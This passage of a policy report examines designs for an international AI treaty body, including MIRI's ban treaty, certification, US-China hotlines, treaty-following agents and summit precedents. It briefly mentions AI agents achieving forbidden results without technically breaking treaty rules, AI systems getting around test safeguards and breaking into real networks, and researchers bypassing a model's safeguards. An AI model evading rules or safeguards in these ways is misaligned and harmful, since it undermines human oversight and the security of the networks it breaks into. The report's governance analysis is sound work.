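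*International AI Institutions* treats enforcing restrictions and distributing benefits as separate jobs for an international body, and leaves open whether one institution should do both. Experience with the Montreal Protocol supports at least coordinating the two. Its compliance committee and its fund exchange information about countries in difficulty, which is useful because a country's request for help may be the first sign that it is about to miss a limit.

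Rewards have to be dependable. When the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline in 2026, foreign users lost access even though they had broken no rule. A country would give up little for access that Washington could end over an unrelated dispute. The treaty could require suppliers to keep serving members in good standing, and allow only its council to order a cut-off, except for short emergency stops. American negotiators would find this hard to accept because it would limit US freedom to impose export controls.

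### What China changes

China makes some of its own AI chips, and the United States already restricts what China can buy. Suppose the same supply of computing is worth 40 to China, but home production covers 60% of it. Foreign supply is then worth only 16. If export controls already block three quarters of that, treaty members can threaten to take away only 4, less than the 10 China would lose by complying. On these terms, members could get China to agree only by also offering to restore the other 12.

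Even that offer may appeal to China less than it seems to. The Straits Times reported that, after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that it had drawn few orders as China tried to develop its own. He thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, so his estimate deserves some caution. But if China is passing up chips it is allowed to buy, access to more of them would not persuade it to accept inspectors. Negotiators would have to offer newer chips, which Washington is least willing to sell.

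A cut-off might also hurt a country badly without preventing a breach. Suppose a country buys 500,000 of the chips from the earlier examples each year and makes another 100,000 that are a third as fast. Losing all imports would cut its annual supply of computing power by 94%. Its own chips would still equal about 33,000 of the faster ones, enough for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 90 days, and it could also use the chips it already had. The sanction would work only if the government cared more about its wider AI industry than about the model from that run.

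Export controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, so the threat of a cut-off should weaken with time. Negotiators who want to trade chip access for inspections have an incentive to do it while foreign chips are still clearly better. Waiting might make sense if Chinese production stalled, but counting on that would be a gamble because the industry has strong government support.

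The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent for recruiting countries that can supply themselves with what a treaty restricts. China and India could both make CFCs, and both stayed out of the original protocol despite its trade rules. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. A similar payment would do little to sway China on AI today. Verified limits on American developers might, because China cannot secure those limits on its own.

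## Complete designs proposed for an AI treaty body

Researchers have proposed several complete institutions for controlling advanced AI, and they disagree most about whom the institution should inspect. The strictest design, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have international inspectors enforce a ban on nearly all large training runs. A certification scheme proposed in 2023 would audit governments and restrict trade with those that regulate AI badly. Other proposals use no inspectors and rely on a hotline between the United States and China, or on AI agents that refuse to break a treaty. If State B were secretly training a model, MIRI's agency could report the run before it ended. Certification could work even faster, but only if B's government wanted the run stopped.

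### A ban with its own agency

MIRI's draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, so the treaty is strict. It prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> limit in many of the earlier examples, and puts runs above 10<sup>22</sup> under supervision. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips like those in the earlier examples would need almost five years to reach the training limit. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because it would make the limit obsolete.

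*Article III* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with the usual assembly, council and secretariat. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France would hold permanent seats on a council of 15, and the assembly would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Most decisions would need a simple majority and no member would have a veto, so the council could outvote the United States or China. The choice of permanent members is odd for an AI body, since the Netherlands and South Korea matter far more to the supply of chips than Russia does.

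The agency's Director-General could immediately change the training limit, the size threshold for controlled chip clusters, or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. A change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This procedure would be far quicker than the OPCW's procedure for changing its chemical lists.

Research is harder to monitor than chips. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests in Article IX that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. It also cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. An agency could plausibly track that many people, but their number will grow as more engineers gain experience.

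*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would let members sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware of any state that appears to be building superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined the treaty. It describes its numerical limits as guesses that need more study, and accepts that governments might prefer smaller first steps that keep a later shutdown possible.

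### Certifying governments

In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would inspect governments. States would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and apply them to their own companies. The organisation would certify each country whose regulation met the standards. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI from those countries, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips.

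The design borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments supervise aviation, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. It needs far fewer inspectors than MIRI's agency because national regulators do the daily work. The import rule would be hard to apply because customs officers can't tell from a car part whether an engineer in an uncertified country used a chatbot to design it.

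Certification also makes it easier to recruit members, because it could start without the United States or China. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join with EU members to require safety testing before release and independent audits as a condition of access to their combined markets. A company might leave one of these markets to avoid an audit, but leaving all of them would be much more expensive. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to the same summary.

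Two other designs fall between certification and a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency that would eventually inspect data centres and a separate agreement on advanced chips. Both designs build on the existing institutes, which would need new legal powers.

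### A smaller agreement for two rivals

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations for the US and Chinese governments before Trump and Xi met in September 2026. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that began in 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments mean the same level of autonomy when they use the term.

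The two governments could adopt all of this without a treaty body. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the official incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy between rivals without restraining either. Jiang's hotline is similar. A hotline can be useful even between governments that distrust each other, but a rule about human control needs more trust because a country under cyberattack cannot see whether a person approved the attack.

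Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only if each government is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), addresses this problem by arguing that the parties can verify, report and independently audit the limits.

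### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that governments use. An agent would follow its government's orders unless they required it to break a designated treaty. For example, if a treaty banned uncontrollably rapid automated AI research, an agent would refuse to do that research. Governments would be very reluctant to reveal every order they gave their agents, and this design could let them reassure each other of their compliance without doing so.

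Someone would still have to decide what the treaty meant. The paper considers letting agents interpret it under the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention, or giving each treaty its own rules of interpretation and an arbitral body. It also argues that international law should hold a state responsible for what its agents do. The proposal does not yet cover private companies' agents, which is a large gap because companies do most AI research.

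A state could also keep a second set of agents that obeyed every order. Inspectors could compare hashes to check that known data centres were running the approved version, but the state could run the other version at a site they did not know about. Even an honest agent might find a way to achieve a forbidden result without technically breaking the treaty. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* concedes this about the institute's similar proposal for agents that follow domestic law. Treaty-following agents could therefore be a useful safeguard alongside inspectors, but could not replace them.

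### The designs side by side

*International AI Institutions* sorts proposed bodies into seven types by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions, handling emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. The last row of the table applies these types to the four designs that differ most.

| | MIRI's draft | Certification | Sisson and Jiang | Treaty-following AI |
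|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training, chip clusters and research | Civilian AI, through national regulation | AI in nuclear decisions and major cyberattacks | Whatever the agents' treaty forbids |
| Who joins | A coalition led by the United States and China | Any state that meets the standards | The United States and China | States that deploy agents |
| Who decides | A council of 15, usually by majority | The organisation certifies, and members apply the trade rules | The two governments | The agents, perhaps with an arbitral body |
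| How anyone checks | Chip tracking and inspections | Audits of governments | Messages between the governments | Checks on which agents are running |
| After a breach | Measures up to and including force | Loss of certification and trade | Talks over the hotline | The state answers for its agents |
| Left open | The exact limits, and whether to start smaller | The standards themselves, and military AI | How to define human control | Whether agents can interpret treaties reliably |
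| Type of body | Enforcement | Coordination and enforcement | Political consensus and emergencies | None; a way of making commitments |

The review warns that people who model proposals on decades-old organisations can underestimate how much diplomacy has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing rules and bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements. Both trends weaken the case for MIRI's design the most. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three broad options: preventing the spread of dangerous AI, verifying mutual limits, and giving one international project a monopoly. They concluded it was too soon to say which was most feasible.

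### One suspected run under two designs

Suppose State B starts the secret 90-day run from the earlier examples, with 20,000 chips. The run would pass MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after about 35 hours. On day 20, State A presents evidence that something is wrong.

Under MIRI's draft, the council seeks consensus on a challenge inspection for 24 hours, then votes. If all 15 members vote, eight votes are enough. On the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, inspectors could send a preliminary report by about day 36, with 54 days of the run left.

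However, the council cannot vote unless ten members attend. If B has a seat, it and five friendly members can block the inspection by not attending. The OPCW's rule on challenge inspections would prevent this.

The certification body would start with B's national regulator. If a company had deceived the government, the regulator could enter the building under domestic law and stop the run within days. But if the government had ordered the run, the regulator would probably report no violation. The certification body would then have to review B's certificate, which might take six months.

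| Who is behind the run | MIRI's agency | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| A company deceiving B's government | Preliminary report around day 36 | B's regulator could stop it within days |
| B's government, in a civilian project | The same, if the council approves and B admits the inspectors | B loses its certificate around day 200 |
| B's armed forces | The same, but B is more likely to refuse entry | Outside the scheme |

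In the second case, B has had its model for 110 days before it loses any trade. Negotiators could combine the designs by certifying most countries and sending international inspectors only to the few with enough chips for a frontier run. Those few would complain of unequal treatment, with some justification, but they are also the countries able to do the most damage.

### Whether the nuclear comparison fits

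Critics say that both the IAEA and MIRI's agency are poor models for AI. Governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends aviation as a better model, because aviation rules have adapted as aircraft developed from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that AI's problems and the organisations involved are too varied for any single global body, and expected several overlapping ones.

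The critics are right that ordinary uses of AI, such as hospital scheduling software, don't need international inspection. The aviation comparison also supports the certification design, which is partly modelled on aviation. But a country might gain a great deal by training a forbidden model before its rivals, whereas it gains little by letting its airliners crash. That incentive is closer to those in arms control, and an agency that dealt only with the largest training runs would avoid most of Carnegie's objection.

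### Concentrated power and capture

Many groups would want to control a body that could stop any large AI project. Dean Ball makes this argument about national licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He thinks AI's risks are too broad for a single agency to handle, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency. An international agency would also face pressure from governments.

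Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, replies that the lack of a proper agency is worse. His example is the American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, after Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the government had not explained its concern in detail. Rasser wants an American review agency with a standard process and protections against capture.

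His argument supports clear procedures more than it supports any particular agency, and MIRI's draft has a weakness in its procedures. The Director-General's emergency changes expire after 30 days, but Article III does not expressly prevent the Director-General from making the same change again once it expires. Removing a Director-General takes a two-thirds vote, so six of the 15 members could keep one in office. The drafters could fix this by banning repeated changes and letting a majority cancel an emergency change immediately.

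### Limits that favour those who cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would have to obey the treaty because courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies did not. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks a deal would be foolish because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as he put it in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

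The claim about China's intentions is hard to test, but the legal systems do differ. That difference is a strong objection to certification, which relies on national regulators, but a weaker one to a treaty that puts foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Sacks's claim is too broad, because existing methods could support at least a modest agreement.

In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that favours a pause reply instead that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the cheat would have to convince everyone they were doing something else. This argument is persuasive for a limit near the frontier, but it does not work for MIRI's limit, which about 320 of the chips in the earlier examples could reach in 90 days.

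Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, warned in Persuasion that the hardware needed to build it could become too small to monitor within a few years. He uses this as a reason to act quickly, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ban could last.

Leaving countries out would make cheating harder to detect. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that verification needs access to the places where the risks are, and those places may not be in friendly countries. Certification at least lets any state qualify, whatever its politics.

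### The benefits a ban would give up

A long ban on training could delay new medicines and other advances. To reduce this loss, the pause that the Mint article describes would require factories to stop making chips that can train frontier models but let them continue making chips that run approved ones, such as those with a model's weights built into the circuit. Developers replace their models too often for such chips to be very attractive now, but a pause would remove that problem. Scientists could still use training chips in facilities under international control. The researchers think this arrangement could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

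Under a ten-year ban, people would keep the benefits of existing models but lose those of models that would otherwise have been trained. Fist and colleagues want any measure taken now to sacrifice little even if the risks of automated AI research turn out to be small. The ban clearly fails that test. Its supporters could answer that measures which sacrifice little are not enough if the danger is extinction.

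The value of a ban depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. Suppose a ten-year ban costs the world half a year's output, while a catastrophe would destroy the next 50 years of it. The ban is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts the danger without a ban at 0.1% would never accept that trade. Someone who puts it at 20% would readily accept it if they believed the ban would work, but a ban that only gave the lead to a less careful government could make catastrophe more likely.

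## Whether summit processes can turn into treaty bodies

Some diplomatic meetings have grown into permanent organisations with powers to check what states do. The conference that produced only a non-binding declaration in Helsinki in 1975 gave its members the right to inspect each other's military exercises in 1986. Other series of meetings ended or handed their work to someone else. Unlike the processes that grew, the AI summits have no fixed set of promises to review at each meeting, and neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in having its AI development checked. Governments could agree on the promises in Geneva in June 2027, but changing what the United States and China want will be much harder.

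### Helsinki: inspections came before the organisation

Thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975 at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The Soviet Union wanted acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments wanted promises on human rights. The military commitments were modest, with states agreeing to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops and to invite observers only if they chose to.

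The signatories also agreed to meet again to review what each had done. The first review, in Belgrade, ended in March 1978 with almost nothing agreed. The next, in Madrid, lasted from 1980 to 1983 and set up separate talks in Stockholm on military confidence-building.

At the Stockholm talks in September 1986, the same 35 states lowered the threshold for giving notice of military exercises to 13,000 troops and accepted short-notice inspections that a host could not refuse. A state had to admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request, but did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987. The agreement was still not a treaty, and it had no secretariat. It became possible mainly because Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the long-standing Soviet objection to foreign inspectors.

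The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe had no permanent staff until November 1990, when the Charter of Paris created a small secretariat and two specialised offices. In the same week, 22 of the participating states signed a binding treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft. The conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in January 1995. It still has no founding treaty. Because it decides by consensus, it had no agreed regular budget for several years after 2021.

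The Helsinki process suggests that the AI summits may not need a secretariat before they can achieve anything, because its participating states gained inspection rights four years before they set up a secretariat. Its review meetings also moved from city to city, as the AI summits do, but every host had to work from the same text.

### The Nuclear Security Summits handed over their work

President Obama invited 47 countries to Washington in April 2010 to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Leaders were expected to bring a specific pledge, known as a "house gift", and few wanted to arrive without one. Chile, Mexico and Ukraine were among the countries that gave up their highly enriched uranium around this time.

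The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits never meant the series to be permanent. At the last summit, which Russia boycotted, the leaders adopted action plans for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two existing partnerships. Senior officials from some of the countries went on meeting as a contact group. The summits had also pressed governments to ratify an amendment strengthening the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. It entered into force five weeks after the last summit, eleven years after its adoption.

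This ending was respectable, but it depended on the IAEA already having nuclear specialists and a mandate. The work also lost the regular attention of presidents and prime ministers. If the AI summits stopped in 2028, the UN panel could take over the scientific assessments and the institutes could keep comparing their test methods, but no organisation would be ready to take over the testing work or verify that promises were kept.

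### Enforcement without a treaty

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with sixteen members and a temporary mandate. By April 1990 it had written forty recommendations for national law, and its members soon began sending experts to review each other's compliance.

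The Financial Action Task Force changed character in June 2000, when it published a list of 15 uncooperative countries and territories. Russia, which was on the list, passed new laws, came off it in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003, though the other members suspended it in 2023 after it invaded Ukraine. In 2019 the members' ministers made the task force's mandate permanent. It has a secretariat in Paris, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, but no treaty obliges them to comply.

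The listing works because banks treat customers in a listed country as risky and demand extra checks. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country is put on the "grey list". The founding members controlled the main financial centres, so exclusion was expensive from the start.

A few countries that control the supply of AI chips could put similar pressure on others. But the task force reviews a country's laws and how well its authorities apply them, so it is a good precedent for certifying national AI regulators but a poor one for finding a training run that a government has hidden.

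### Vienna to Montreal in thirty months

States adopted the Vienna ozone convention on 22 March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They failed to agree on CFC limits in Vienna, so they asked the UN Environment Programme to restart the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987. That request probably mattered more than the convention's general duties. The convention did not enter into force until a year after governments signed the protocol.

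British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months after the Vienna meeting. Scientists still disputed its cause when countries signed the protocol, but the discovery made the subject urgent. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, publicly supported international limits in September 1986. The United States was already pushing for strong controls, and American companies preferred rules that also bound their European competitors.

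AI companies have a similar reason to want common rules, but unlike DuPont, they have no prospect of selling a substitute. The ozone talks also did not require anyone to give up a possible military advantage.

### A monitoring network without its treaty

Negotiators in Geneva had nearly finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in August 1996 when India blocked it. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* describes how Australia bypassed the consensus requirement by taking the draft directly to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

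Those votes could not bring the treaty into force, because that requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. In November 1996, without waiting for the treaty to take effect, the signatories set up a preparatory commission with a provisional secretariat in Vienna. They have funded it ever since, recently at roughly $130 million a year. Most of its planned monitoring network now operates, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

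The commission could start quickly because scientists had spent twenty years testing the methods. Its members also want the data for their own uses, including tsunami warnings. Australia hosts 21 of the monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and the Lowy Institute says this has given it technical skill and political standing.

An AI agreement could also include a preparatory commission. Its staff could build a chip register and test monitoring equipment during the years when parliaments were deciding whether to ratify, but the commission could not force entry into a data centre.

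### What five cases can prove

| | Permanent staff | Membership | Recurring review | Technical work | Great-power interest at the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki process | From 1990, after inspections began | 35 states at first | Yes, against one text | Little at first | High on both sides by 1986 |
| Nuclear Security Summits | None | 47 countries in 2010 | Four summits with national pledges | Left mostly to the IAEA | High at first; Russia absent by 2016 |
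| Financial Action Task Force | Yes, in Paris | 16, then most of the world through regional bodies | Peer reviews | Detailed standards | High in the G7 |
| Ozone treaties | Yes, through the UN | Open to all | Regular meetings of parties | Scientific panels | High in the United States |
| Test ban commission | Provisional, from 1996 | Any state that signs | Regular meetings of signatories | Global sensor network | Enough to pay for monitoring, but not to ratify |

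These cases are famous largely because they produced results, so we can't use them to estimate how often summit processes turn into treaty bodies. A fair estimate would require a list of all the summit series that governments have started, including the forgotten ones. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 created a court of arbitration that still exists, but the third conference never took place because the First World War began. The five cases also differ in at least five ways, so nobody can isolate which feature made a process succeed.

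These precedents can still disprove some sweeping claims. States accepted inspectors without a treaty under the Helsinki process, and they built a monitoring system through the test ban commission before the treaty took effect. Anyone who argues that either is impossible for AI needs a reason specific to AI.

The cases also show that the early stages of a process can look like failure for years. The AI summits are about three years old. At nearly the same age, the Helsinki process had just finished the fruitless Belgrade meeting. The Stockholm agreement came eight years later, and AI developers may move too fast for governments to take that long.

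### Permanent staff for the summits

Without asking every participant, Switzerland could agree with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, to share a small staff that would keep a public list of unfinished commitments. The list would begin with the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul to work on. If ten staff cost 200,000 francs each per year (an invented figure), the total would be two million francs a year, about a third of what Switzerland expects the main event to cost.

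No government could veto such an office, but a later host could underfund or ignore it, and American officials could refuse to deal with it. A more serious risk is that it becomes skilled at organising conferences and never develops into a treaty body.

The Swiss government wants a stable dialogue from the Geneva summit, but Linda de Ventura and 14 other members of parliament proposed that it use the summit to begin a process towards a binding agreement on severe AI risks. The government opposed the proposal, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

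The Swiss government did accept a set of motions from members of all the parliamentary groups. The motions call on it to work in Geneva for common minimum standards on extreme risks and to support an international network for independent evaluation and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that the government gave no reasons for accepting them and that the National Council, the lower house, votes next.

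Gerhard Andrey, one of the members behind these motions, wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel is for banking. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, he writes that the government has become interested in the idea after hesitating at first. The comparison is apt because the committee of bank supervisors that meets in Basel sets standards it has no legal power to impose, and national regulators put them into law. A summit secretariat could realistically aim for the same role, but another body would have to carry out inspections.

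### The institutes as a technical arm

The AI safety institutes already compare test methods. They could next agree to accept one another's test results when the tests follow a common procedure. They could then run a joint verification exercise in a working data centre, with one team trying to hide a large training run and another trying to find it.

Companies could block this by refusing access to their models or buildings, since the network has no right to demand it. The American institute could also withhold its cooperation, because it has a duty to guard against foreign regulation of American companies. China is not a member of the network, so it would have little reason to trust the network's findings.

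Countries without leading AI developers could help with verification. The Lowy Institute argues that a verifier with its own frontier laboratories might be lenient with them or use inspections to learn a rival's methods. Australia has no such laboratories, and it has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, where researchers could test power monitoring and other verification methods. The institute concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States would keep China from seeing it as neutral, so it would be better as one contributor to a mixed team.

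In Australia, one office has expertise in verifying nuclear and chemical treaties and another tests AI models, but neither is responsible for verifying AI agreements. Many other countries probably have the same gap, which each could close without international negotiations.

Governments have shown some interest in a larger role for the institutes. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the British institute's expertise and plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants more exchanges on risk assessment but says that countries may take different approaches to monitoring models. This level of support is enough for joint testing but falls well short of accepting a common inspector.

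### A framework convention at the United Nations

The General Assembly could pass a resolution that creates a committee to negotiate a framework convention and sets a date for the first protocol. Judging by the ozone talks, the date matters. The convention could set up an assembly and a secretariat, and a later protocol could cover declarations of large training runs.

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland, along with other leaders, asked UN members to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

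Twenty-two leaders backed the call at first, and by 20 November the signatories covered 32 states and the European Commission. The first group included the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines. It also included the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit and has now endorsed exploring an institution with a verification role. However, the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list, and that the call creates no agency or binding rule.

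The UN's proposal is softer. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Like the main summits, the Bridgetown meeting left out military AI.

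Guterres leaves office in December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has also proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the summit's final declaration named no donors. Similar funding helped bring developing countries into the ozone treaties. Without such a fund, many governments would see a convention mainly as rules written by richer countries.

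If the negotiators worked by consensus, any state could block a draft. A majority in the General Assembly could still adopt the text, as it did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but could not make the United States or China ratify it. If neither country joined, the body created by the convention could still collect incident reports and train staff.

Time is the other problem. The Montreal Protocol took effect about 45 months after the Vienna convention was adopted. Guterres is asking for less than a convention by November 2027, but even if states adopted one by then and matched the speed of the ozone talks, a protocol would not take effect until around August 2031. At the middle estimate of progress in algorithms, the compute needed for a given capability would fall nearly 50-fold during those 45 months. Talks on autonomous weapons have been slower. Governments began them in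 Geneva in 2014 and recently extended them to 2028.

In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, argues that governments should not wait for a global agreement, which would take years while AI companies carried on. He thinks politicians are losing control of those companies, not of a technology, and he would enforce existing European law and the laws against hacking, with large fines or prison for executives. This would be quicker than a treaty and could deter a careless company, but it would not stop a project that a government had ordered. A government that expected foreign rivals to continue might also be reluctant to punish its own developers. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate a treaty.

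### Starting with the United States and China

A small agreement between the two countries could later admit others. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the 1963 test ban in less than two weeks, and more than 100 states joined it afterwards. For AI, the first concrete step would be to open the planned incident channel and test it with a simulated incident. A joint trial of monitoring equipment on a few racks of chips could follow.

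US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the new dialogue had begun and that the two governments were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That would be more useful than only exchanging views on risks and benefits, the purpose announced in September.

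Either government can end this process by not attending. The US Senate could also block a formal treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, although a president can make a smaller agreement without the Senate. Other countries would have had no say in the limits, and might object that two competitors had written rules to protect their lead. The two governments could weaken that objection by publishing the rules for joining at the start and giving new members a vote on later changes.

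This route offers the best chance of restraining the most advanced developers, since the countries that host most of them would be bound from the start, but it has produced the least so far. Shih and colleagues treat verification as preparation for more ambitious cooperation, which seems about right. The Helsinki governments gave each other notice of troop movements for a decade before they accepted inspectors.

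### What stands in the way, and what is pushing

American opposition is the biggest political obstacle. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". These statements leave room for a hotline and perhaps for joint tests, but little for an international inspectorate. Trump would have to sign any agreement that requires an American president's signature before January 2029.

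American opinion is not uniform either. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that people could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than themselves. Neither can change American foreign policy, but a future administration could draw on such views.

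Changing hosts and themes are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because the AI summits could copy the Helsinki meetings by adopting a short list of measurable promises that later hosts cannot drop unless the governments that made them agree.

Companies cannot join a treaty between states, but they can make parallel promises. Several did so on 9 November, when Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and developers for an online meeting. In the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the developers agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down. Tests would cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

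By 20 November, 17 states and 10 developers had endorsed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed, but that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power. The presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Still, the proposed directory is a good idea, and governments could later make it compulsory under national law.

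Events have pushed governments the other way. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real networks. Their call, the US–China channel, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit all came within about four months after the July attack on Hugging Face, though the attack did not necessarily cause all of them.

Some of the pressure comes from industry. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Public appeals such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter ask for restraint, but the Lowy Institute argues that a slowdown would have to be collective and written into an international agreement.

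DuPont's change of position helped the ozone talks, so these appeals deserve to be taken seriously. But a company risks little by making one unless it also accepts a specific limit. A laboratory would show more commitment by letting an international team test monitoring equipment in one of its data centres and publish the failures.

The pressures of 2026 look strong enough to produce shared incident reporting and joint technical trials, but not yet inspections. Gorbachev's change of policy shows that a great power's position can shift within a couple of years, though summit planners cannot count on such a shift.

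### What Geneva could decide

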